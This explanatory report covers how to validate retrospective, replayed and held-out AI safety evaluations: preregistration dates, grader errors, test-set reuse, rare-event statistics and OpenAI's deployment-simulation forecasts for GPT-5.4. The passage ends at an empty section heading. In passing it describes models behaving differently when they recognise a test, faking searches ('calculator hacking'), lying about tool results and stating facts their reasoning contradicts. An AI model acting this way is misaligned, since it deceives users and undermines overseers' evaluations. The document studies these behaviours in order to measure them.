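# Reporting and validating retrospective and held-out safety evaluations of AI models

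## What retrospective, held-out and replayed evaluations are

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves in situations where it could do harm or mislead someone. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and report some of the results in the system card published with it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's usual test material as a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and real prompts chosen for being difficult or adversarial. Such prompts can reveal that a model is capable of a failure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will occur across millions of ordinary conversations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

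Developers can also use their own records as evidence. A company with a deployed model has real conversations (its production traffic) and, if things have gone wrong, records of those incidents. It can test a new model or safeguard on either. This can provide stronger evidence than testing on prompts the company wrote, but that depends heavily on how the company ran the test.

The terms for such tests are still used loosely. In a call for comments that ran to March 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

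### Three kinds of evaluation

A retrospective evaluation uses past data or incidents whose outcomes are already known or could be looked up. Suppose a company has built a new monitor, a program that watches an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a browser) and pauses it if it oversteps its instructions. The company runs the monitor on transcripts of twenty incidents from the spring and counts the alarms. This test takes little work because the company already knows which transcripts are bad. But a monitor that raised an alarm on every transcript would score twenty out of twenty, so the company also needs to test it on transcripts of harmless work.

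A replay restarts a recorded situation and lets something new happen in it. For example, a company might take last month's conversations with its current model, keep each one up to a certain user message (the prefix), and delete the answer that followed. The candidate model, which the company is considering releasing, then writes a new answer to each prefix, and the company counts how many of the answers are bad across many thousands of prefixes. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested, works this way. This is sometimes called resampling when the model regenerates only the next response. The record doesn't contain the user's reply to the new answer, so this kind of replay covers only a single turn.

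The company could also replay the incidents by putting the agent back into a reconstruction of the original environment with the monitor switched on, rather than running the monitor over old transcripts. OpenAI ran such a test before it restored internal access to a long-running model, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that an agent in a replay will not necessarily repeat the bad action. The transcript of an incident always contains the misbehaviour, but the agent may behave well in the replay, leaving nothing for the monitor to catch or miss.

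Whether a replay is retrospective depends on when it is run. Before the candidate model is released, it has no record in real use, and a replay is a forecast of that record. If the company runs the same replay six months after release, with the same prefixes and code, the replay is a retrospective evaluation.

A held-out evaluation uses test data that the developer has kept away from some process that could adapt to it. In the simplest case, that process is training. Suppose a team writes 1,000 harmful requests, trains a model to refuse 800 of them and sets the other 200 aside. If the model then refuses 99% of the 800 but only 80% of the 200, it has overfit to the requests it was trained on. The team could not have detected this from the 800 alone.

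### Held out from what?

Data can be held out from the model's training, from the tuning of the evaluation, or from the people who choose what to publish, so describing data as "held out" without specifying which is incomplete.

Most readers will assume that "held-out" means held out from training. Test items fail to meet this condition when they appear in the training data, which researchers call contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, defines contamination as a "sufficient presence" of a test sequence within a training sequence, and treats finding it as an approximate text search. The hard part is distinguishing a copy of a test item from a document that is merely the item's source. One way to avoid the search is a temporal holdout, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its methods. A temporal holdout uses only test data that people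 created after the model's training data ended.

Companies do train models on what their users write, so even last month's conversations may be in a candidate model's training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists user data among the training material. The study by Williams and colleagues used traffic from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and that permission could also cover training. Readers of any replay study should therefore ask whether the candidate was trained on the replayed conversations or similar ones.

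A team can also fit the evaluation to the data, even if the model never adapts to it. The team has to decide how to sample the conversations, imitate the tools that the model called, and word the instructions for judging the model's answers. If it keeps adjusting these until the replay reproduces a rate that it already knows, it has fitted the evaluation to that rate. The usual remedy is to split the data at random, make all the adjustments on one part, and run the finished procedure once on the other. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a public registry of research plans, recommends this in *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*.

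Reports least often mention whether the data were held out from the choice of what to publish. Even if the data influenced neither the model nor the evaluation procedure, a company may look at the results for twenty kinds of misbehaviour and publish only twelve. The data are held out from that choice only if the company committed in advance to what it would report, or if someone else does the reporting.

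A data set can be held out in one sense but not in others. Suppose a candidate model's training data ended in June and the company replays conversations from September, which are therefore held out from training. In October the team compares the replay with rates it has already measured and rewrites the judging instructions four times until the two agree, so the data are no longer held out from tuning. The company then leaves out the categories where agreement stayed poor, so the data also affect which results it reports. "We evaluated the model on held-out data" would still be true in the sense that the model wasn't trained on the data, but it would mislead nearly all readers.

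Two schemes from the summer of 2026 offer different protections. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which a Google model was run on outside evaluators' prompts inside an encrypted environment. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. This prevents the developer from training on the prompts or tuning anything to them, but it does not determine who decides what to publish. In a separate programme, NIST (2026) offers to test models on sequestered data and will publish the scores itself, with the dataset, metric and uncertainty for each eligible model. This removes most of the developer's choice about reporting, though a company can still decline to submit a model.

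Ordinary practice is messier than either scheme. According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, specialists outside the development team attacked the model by hand, but their high-level findings went back to that team. Sharing findings is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it means the developers may already have worked on the weaknesses that the next round of attacks tests. The company also revises its automated tests, and warns in the card that the scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

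### The date of the forecast

The value of an evaluation that predicts something depends heavily on when the researchers committed to the prediction. There are three possibilities, ranging from strong to weak.

A forecast made before the model's release is the strongest kind. The outcomes do not exist yet, so nobody can have fitted the forecast to them, on purpose or by accident. It is also the only kind that shows what the developer could have known when it decided to release the model. Outsiders can rely on it only if there is a preregistration, a time-stamped public record of the predictions and the rules for analysing them.

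The next type is the outcome-blinded forecast, which researchers make after release but before they look at the outcomes. If the blinding holds, they cannot have fitted the forecast to the measured results, but they may still have a rough idea of the outcomes from users' public complaints or from a colleague who has seen a dashboard. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis*, a tutorial for researchers who work with existing data, warns that prior knowledge of the data can bias both the hypotheses and the analyses. The Center for Open Science accepts registrations of studies that use existing data if the researchers certify that they have not accessed the data and explain who has.

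A forecast made by researchers who already know the outcomes, sometimes called a retroactive prediction, rules out neither kind of influence. It can still expose a poor method, since there is little reason to trust a method on unknown results if it cannot reproduce a known one. Success is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have adjusted the method until it gave the known result.

One study can contain all three. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved their procedure and registered new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had inspected the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with. They describe this history in an appendix and do not call the corrected analysis blind.

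Shorter accounts tend to lose such distinctions. The company's own summary, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and leaves out the April date. The Decoder's news report, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, says the researchers locked in their estimates before they could look at usage data. That is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean before release. The term's meaning also varies by field. In clinical research, as Center for Open Science's *Choosing the Right Preregistration Template* explains, a study counts as prospectively registered if the plan was registered before the first patient enrolled. In other fields it is generally enough to register before analysing the data, which includes looking at summary statistics. The April forecasts meet the looser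 standard but fall far short of the clinical one, so a report should give the dates and not rely on the label.

### Graders, prevalence and baselines

Most of these evaluations depend on a grader, a model or person that labels whether an output shows a given misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues used a language model with written instructions for each category, and it labelled only the last response in each conversation. They froze the instructions before making the forecasts and used the same ones on real traffic after release. If the instructions had changed in between, that change alone could have caused a difference between the forecasts and the later results.

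A frozen grader can still be inaccurate. Suppose that 10 responses in 100,000 are bad, and that the grader catches all of them but also flags one harmless response in every thousand. It will report about 110 bad responses, eleven times the true number. It will make the same errors after release, so the forecast and the later measurement may agree closely while both are badly wrong. Only a separate check of the labels, usually by people, would expose the error. Another concern is that the grader and the graded model may come from the same company. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used an OpenAI model to judge systems from four developers, and acknowledged that the model might be "marking its own homework".

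Prevalence is the share of responses that the grader flags. For rare behaviours, it is convenient to state it per 100,000 responses. It describes only the traffic it was measured on, so a rate from consumer chat can't be assumed to hold for coding agents. Measured prevalence also depends on how many responses the evaluators sampled. In a sample of N responses, a behaviour with true prevalence p will show up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Sheahan and Carroll used samples of about 100,000, where one flagged response corresponds to 0.001%. At that size, the true rate has to be at least roughly 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, so a behaviour can have a true rate above zero even if the evaluators find no cases.

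The error factor measures how close a forecast came. It is the larger of the predicted and measured rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error factor of 1. Suppose a company predicts 12 cases per 100,000 and later measures 15, which gives an error factor of 1.25. If the previous model's rate was 14, predicting no change would have been more accurate, with an error factor of only 1.07.

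A baseline is a simple method that a forecast should beat. One baseline assumes that the new model's rate will equal the previous model's. It is hard to beat when little changes between models, but it can never predict a change. If the measured rate had been 60, a forecast of 40 would have been off by a factor of 1.5 and the baseline by a factor of more than 4. Williams and colleagues used this baseline and a second one based on OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on such hard prompts don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, so for each category they fitted a line between the logarithms of the test scores and of the real rates for three earlier models, and used it to predict the new model's rate. Whether a method looks useful can depend on the choice of baseline, so readers need the baseline's error factor as well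 as the method's.

### Three questions for any such report

Fidelity is how closely a replay reproduces whatever affects the behaviour under study. A conversation about poetry can be replayed from little more than its text, but replaying a coding agent's work requires the files as they were that day, and perhaps the network failure that led it to improvise. One direct check of fidelity is a same-model replay, which runs a deployed model on its own past traffic and compares the results with its real record. Because the model has not changed, any difference must come from the set-up or from chance.

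To judge whether a result was tuned to the test data, the reader needs to know which processes had access to that data, and when. OpenAI, for example, built new safeguards because of agent incidents like the ones it then replayed to test them. A good score on that replay shows that the company dealt with known failures, but it is much weaker evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

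An evaluation can mislead if its data was chosen for the result. If a company tests its monitor on six incidents, readers need to know how many there were to choose from, who picked the six, and whether they had already seen how the monitor performed. Six out of six is a fair result if the company had only six incidents on file, but if it had twenty, the other fourteen matter more than the score.

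## How reuse, selection and rare events distort a test result

When a developer reports the best of several results, that result will on average be better than the true value, even if the developer ran every test properly. The size of this error can be calculated with simple probability.

### The best of k results

Suppose a company saves 20 versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and tests each on 400 harmful prompts. Unknown to the company, all 20 give an unsafe answer 10% of the time. The measured rates will still differ by chance. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

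Suppose every checkpoint has a true rate of 10%, measured with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. A single checkpoint then has about a one in ten chance of scoring 8% or lower. With 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The lowest of 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the company should expect its best checkpoint to score about 10 − 1.87 × 1.5 = 7.2%.

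An error bar doesn't help, because the usual 95% interval around 7.2% runs from about 4.7% to 9.7% and excludes the true rate of 10%. The table shows how the expected best result changes with the number of checkpoints and prompts when every checkpoint has that true rate.

| Checkpoints tested | Expected best, 400 prompts each | Expected best, 1,600 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
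| 5 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 8.1% |

Four times as many prompts halve the bias. Extra checkpoints increase it, but more and more slowly.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because checkpoints of one model tend to fail on the same prompts. Shared errors move all the scores together, so the company gains less by picking the best one. If half the variance is shared, the expected best of 20 is about 8.0%. But the company may also be choosing among grader instructions, months of traffic or categories of misbehaviour, and every such choice gives it more results to pick from.

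Repeating significance tests also makes a false positive more likely. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that a 5% false-positive rate holds only for a test applied exactly once. If a company makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

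Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is reasonable, and it usually produces a better model if the checkpoints really differ. The mistake is to report the score used to make the choice. The company can fix this by testing the chosen checkpoint on 400 new prompts, where its expected score is the true 10%.

### Why a test set wears out

In the checkpoint example, the company had all 20 candidates before it saw any results. Statisticians call such tests fixed, or non-adaptive, and they need only a small correction. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound. If a team measures k fixed candidates on n independent test items, the probability that at least one measured rate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 items and a 5% chance of exceeding the margin of error, that margin is 2.1 percentage points for one candidate and 3.6 for a thousand.

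Most safety work is adaptive. A team tests a safeguard, reads the score, changes something and tests again. Each score depends on both the true rate and luck in which prompts the test contains. When the team keeps a change because the score improved, it is selecting partly for luck, and the next version builds on that change. The safeguard gradually fits the test set even though nobody trained it on those prompts. The bound above no longer applies because the later candidates depend on the test data.

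Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a held-out set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 attributes of noise and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size in each. She then built a classifier from the 500 strongest and tested it on the same held-out set, where it appeared to be over 63% accurate, although it did no better than chance on fresh data.

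The analyst's procedure looks careful because she confirmed every attribute on held-out data before using it. A safety team does much the same if it tests 200 candidate filter rules on its held-out prompts, keeps the ones that help, and reports the combined filter's score on the same prompts.

Deliberate gaming can distort scores even more. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards, such as those hosted by Kaggle. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept submission contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it. The gap between the apparent and true score then grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. If the submissions are fixed in advance, the error grows only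 as √(log k/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the gap from the attack by ten, but multiplies the error for fixed submissions by only about 1.7.

An ordinary safety team isn't trying to extract the test answers, so √(k/n) is a worst case. Later evidence on how much reuse distorts results on real test sets comes from comparing scores on seen and unseen data.

### The reusable holdout

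A new test set for every decision would solve the problem, but it is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose putting an algorithm, Thresholdout, between the team and the held-out data. The team can use its training set however it likes. For each version of its safeguard, it submits a measure with values between 0 and 1, such as whether the safeguard failed on a prompt. Thresholdout then works as follows:

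1. It computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, for example 0.04, after adding random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The team learns only that the two were close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
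5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The added noise ensures that no single held-out item has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy, so the team can't learn enough about individual items to fit them. In the experiment where the data were pure noise, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, she still found a good classifier.

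The number of questions asked of a held-out set can grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, calls this limit on "bad" hypotheses a weakness. A team whose changes often overfit will reach the limit quickly.

The proof also assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from one distribution. Red-team prompts often come in families of near-copies, so a set of 1,000 may contain much less information than 1,000 independent prompts would. The proven guarantee requires far more items than most safety tests have. Answering 1,000 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, would take about 17 million held-out items under the theorem's constants. If the 1,000 questions were fixed in advance, about 530 items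 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires, and say they don't intend the theoretical settings for direct use. For a set of a few thousand prompts, Thresholdout is better seen as a sensible design with some experimental support than as a source of guarantees.

The same paper also has a simpler result. If everything the team has learned from the test set fits into b bits, the probability of a misleading next result rises by a factor of at most 2^b. With 3,000 independent prompts, the chance that a fixed safeguard's measured rate is off by more than 5 points is below one in a million. After the team has seen ten pass-or-fail answers, that chance is still at most 0.06%. After twenty, the bound is about 64%, which is too high to be useful. The bound becomes useless after fewer results if the team sees every score to four decimal places,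 and sooner still if it reads the failed prompts.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, releases less information and offers a weaker guarantee. It keeps a record of the lowest failure rate so far, measures each new version on the held-out data, and compares the result with the record. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and updates the record. Otherwise it publishes the old record again.

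This works because the record can't improve many times. With a margin of one point, it can fall only about 100 times between 100% and zero. The whole history therefore fits in a small number of bits, even after thousands of submissions, so the team has learned little about the test items. The worst-case error of the published record is then on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For k = 1,000 submissions and n = 4,000 items, that is about 0.16, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.04 for fixed candidates and 0.5 for an attacker who sees every score.

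Choosing the margin is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a variant that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two model versions. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, and the ranking hardly changed, partly because the competition had little overfitting to correct. They suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild in practice because people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are effectively running the Ladder themselves.

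The Ladder has a serious drawback for safety work. It reports the score of the best version so far, so the published number stays the same even if the latest version is much worse than the last one. A company deciding whether to release the latest version needs to know about that decline, and the published number doesn't show it.

The guarantee also weakens if one group has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required sample size grows as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error within 5 points requires 8,000 items for one account and 80,000 for ten. The same applies to a company where ten teams each query the same test set and share what they learn.

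### The probability of backtest overfitting

Thresholdout and the Ladder have to be in place before testing starts. Bailey and colleagues offer a check that a team can run afterwards, if it has kept all its results. They study backtests, which are retrospective evaluations that simulate how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. An investor can easily try thousands of strategies and present the best.

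"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" defines this probability as the chance that the option chosen for performing best on one set of data ranks below the median on other data. To estimate it for a safeguard, a team would make a table with a row for each period of past traffic and a column for each configuration it tried. It would divide the rows into an even number of blocks, say 16, find the best configuration on eight of them, and check how that configuration ranks on the other eight. It would repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The estimate is the share of cases in which the chosen configuration ranks below the median on the other eight blocks.

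In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random, so there was no pattern to find, and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. A conventional test gave less than a 1% chance that the best rule's performance was due to luck. The overfitting procedure put the probability of overfitting at 55%. When they added a real monthly effect to the prices, the best rule looked only slightly better, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

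The procedure needs the record of every trial because it compares the winner with everything else the team tried. If the team kept only the winner's results, nobody can calculate the probability. Deleting a configuration that won on one half of the data and failed on the other removes the kind of event that the procedure counts. Bailey and colleagues compare this to removing patients from a drug trial after finding that the drug didn't work on them. Adding hopeless configurations also biases the estimate, because it lowers the median and makes the winner look more reliable.

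A high value doesn't necessarily mean that the chosen safeguard is bad. The 20 equal checkpoints would score about 50%, because the winner on one half of the data is no more likely than any other to do well on the other half. The choice among them was arbitrary, as the score correctly indicates, but they might all be excellent. A low value doesn't rule out a faulty grader or a change in user behaviour outside the recorded period, because the procedure can't detect either. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing a strategy by minimising this probability, because that would overfit the check.

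They are more critical of ordinary held-out tests, which they call unreliable for backtests, partly because such tests ignore the number of trials. That criticism applies when the researcher consults the held-out data while choosing a configuration. If a team fixes one configuration first and then scores it once on unseen data, the number of earlier trials doesn't bias the score. They also object that experienced investors already know roughly what markets did in the held-out period. This objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to a safety team that lived through last spring's incidents.

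### When nothing bad happened

Many safety evaluations find zero instances of the behaviour they test for. By the sampling formula given earlier, a behaviour with a true rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of not appearing in n independent responses. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

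When a test of n prompts produces no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A model that passes all 400 prompts in a test could still fail on up to 0.75% of such prompts. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, a developer would need three million responses without a failure.

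The limit applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety practice, notes that the rule of three can be used for age and gender subgroups. A developer with 100,000 clean responses can claim an overall limit of 3 per 100,000, but if only 2,000 of those responses were in Swahili, the limit for Swahili is 150 per 100,000.

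A test that finds no failures is also only as reliable as its method of detecting them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers checked for adverse effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader catches only half the bad responses, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### The threshold in the GPT-5.4 preregistration

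The rule of three covers one behaviour that the evaluators already know how to recognise. Before it looked at real GPT-5.4 traffic, the OpenAI team made a broader prediction, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a certain rate. Williams and colleagues derive that rate from four numbers:

- a sample of about 700,000 conversations;
- at least 10 occurrences in the sample before the audit is sure to find a new type;
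- at most 10 new types in total;
- a total error probability of 5%.

The team divides the 5% equally among 10 possible types, which allows each a 0.5% chance of being missed. It then needs the rate at which a behaviour would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times in the sample. Counts of rare events closely follow a Poisson distribution, for which this chance is 0.5% when the expected count is 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. By the union bound, the chance of any of several failures is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of missing one or more types above this rate is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

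The threshold depends little on the limit of 10 new types, which looks arbitrary. If the limit were 100, the threshold would rise only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

The threshold depends much more on the assumption that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it finds every new type of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times. To do this, the audit must detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet from as few as 10 cases in 700,000 conversations. If it instead detects each case with a probability of one half and needs 10 detected cases, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000 conversations. If it detects one case in ten, the threshold rises to 28.6 per 100,000.

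The audit might also miss every instance of a type, perhaps because each one looks like normal helpfulness, and more data won't fix that. If the audit misses 10% of the types that occur often enough, a single new type has more than a 10% chance of going undetected, which is more than twice the error the team allowed for all types together.

The evidence for high recall is limited, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour. They report that their audit would have caught a new behaviour, "calculator hacking", before the release of GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. At the rate later measured for GPT-5.2, 11 per 100,000, this behaviour would appear about 77 times in a sample of 700,000, so catching it is weak evidence that the audit would catch behaviours that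 appear 10 times.

By the rule of three, the team would need to plant about 59 different unfamiliar behaviours in the traffic, with 10 copies of each, and find every one to have 95% confidence that the audit finds at least 95% of such types. One success out of one is compatible with a recall as low as 5%. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new type, which is useful evidence against common new failures, but the figure of 2.86 per 100,000 is much more precise than the evidence for the assumption behind it.

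Even with perfect recall, a rate just below the threshold would mean nearly 300 cases a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is a little under 10%.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

A small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour, as in the earlier example of a grader that reported eleven times the true number. If a share p of responses are bad, and the grader catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is s × p + f × (1 − p). When p is tiny, the false alarms, f × (1 − p), can easily outnumber the bad responses caught, s × p.

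The lowest GPT-5.4 rate that Williams and colleagues measured was 2.2 per 100,000, for responses in which the model's reasoning mentions being in an evaluation. In 700,000 responses, that is about 15 flags. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rate was 0.5 per 100,000 and the grader caught 80% of real cases but wrongly flagged 1.8 harmless responses per 100,000. It would flag about 3 real cases and 12 to 13 false ones, which also gives 2.2 per 100,000. More than four in five flags would be wrong, even though the grader would have classified over 99.99% of responses correctly.

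False alarms also hide changes in the true rate. If the next model's true rate doubled to 1.0 per 100,000, the measured rate would rise only from 2.2 to 2.6. In a sample of this size, that is about three extra flags, less than the chance variation of about four, so a developer could honestly report that the rate had barely changed.

Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations as real use or an evaluation. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests, but it also classified 5.38% of real traffic as evaluations, often because users were casually testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The model separates the two kinds of conversation very well when both are common, but if only one conversation in 1,000 were an evaluation, it would produce about 54 false alarms for every evaluation it correctly identified.

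A small validation set can't show whether a grader's rare flags are correct. If people check 1,000 harmless responses and find that the grader flagged none, the rule of three still allows a false-positive rate of up to 300 per 100,000. The production count gives a tighter limit. If the grader flags only 2.2 per 100,000 production responses, its false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 2.2 per 100,000, but every one of those flags could still be wrong.

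For rare categories, the easiest check is for people to read all the flagged responses. With 15 flags, this takes an afternoon and shows how many are correct. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example above, there would be on average fewer than one missed case among nearly 700,000 unflagged responses, so no feasible amount of reading would reveal the grader's miss rate. The team has to estimate it from examples it already knows are bad, and those may be easier to recognise than the ones in real traffic.

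## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

In June 2026, OpenAI published forecasts of how often its model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, together with the rates it later measured in real use. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts with deployment simulation, which uses a new model to regenerate the answers in past conversations. The simulation detected some real changes between models. But overall it was no more accurate than guessing that nothing would change, and it underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21.

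The method grew out of what OpenAI called production evaluations. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, who also co-wrote the June paper, described these on the company's research blog in December 2025. They reported two deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1, asking users for needless confirmation and calculator hacking (the fake searches mentioned earlier). OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that this research had predicted whether a model's true rates would show "very significant increases". The June paper tested the more ambitious claim that replays can forecast the rates themselves.

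### The five steps

Deployment simulation works as follows:

1. The team samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the deployed model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in a set-up as close to the real product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
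4. The team adds any new kinds to the list and freezes the grader's instructions. The share of answers that the grader flags in each category is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

The forecast is the simulated rate, with no correction for known biases. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns instead of one but found no meaningful improvement.

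The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. It excluded business customers, employees, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore apply to ordinary text conversations in ChatGPT, and only to users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

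The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned, and reasoning in which the model mentions being in an evaluation. Forecasts for three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) give 60 pairs of predicted and measured rates. Only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blinded, and the team made the other 40 retrospectively.

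### Two baselines and a scoring rule

The team registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4. The primary one was that the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates. The secondary one was that it would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. Those tests cover only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are disallowed content. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would appear above the detection threshold in the previous section.

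Most of the paper uses error factors, but the formal tests of the first two hypotheses use a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a rate p and the grader then flags K of N real responses, the score per response is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising given the forecast, and the best score comes from forecasting exactly K/N. A forecast of zero would score infinitely badly if even one case occurred, so the team adds half a case to each count before turning it into a forecast.

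For rare behaviours, if the real rate is r, the forecast is f and the baseline is b, the forecast's score minus the baseline's is about r × ln(b/f) + f − b. A negative result means the forecast did better than the baseline.

In the Hate category, the grader flagged 17.9 responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 39.0, so the predicted rise was about a third of the actual one. The prediction was off by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.2 when the GPT-5.2 rate is used as the forecast. The score difference between the two forecasts is 39.0 × ln(17.9/25.1) + 25.1 − 17.9, or about −6 per 100,000 responses.

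The simulation did worse than an assumption of no change on Fabricated Facts, the category in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The GPT-5.2 rate was 267.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted a fall to 127.2, but the rate rose to 322.3. The simulation was off by a factor of 2.5, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of 1.2. The score difference is nearly +100, more than sixteen times the size of the simulation's advantage on Hate.

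The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for these two categories and two others that strongly affect the result. The last column shows the score difference per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Forecast's error factor | Previous rate's error factor | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −6 |
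| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | +100 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | −97 |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 | +57 |
| Total of all 20 categories | | | | | | +65 |

The score gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones. Three of the 20 categories, Fabricated Facts, Lying About Tools and Calculator Hacking, make up about four-fifths of the score differences, ignoring sign. This is odd because Williams and colleagues write that they care more about large multiplicative errors than about absolute ones. But a score based on error factors would not have changed the conclusion much, since the geometric mean of the 20 error factors is 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the previous rates.

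The team calculated the p-value with a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, each category's score difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore goes through all 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine categories' differences and counts how often the average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average did.

### Three sets of results

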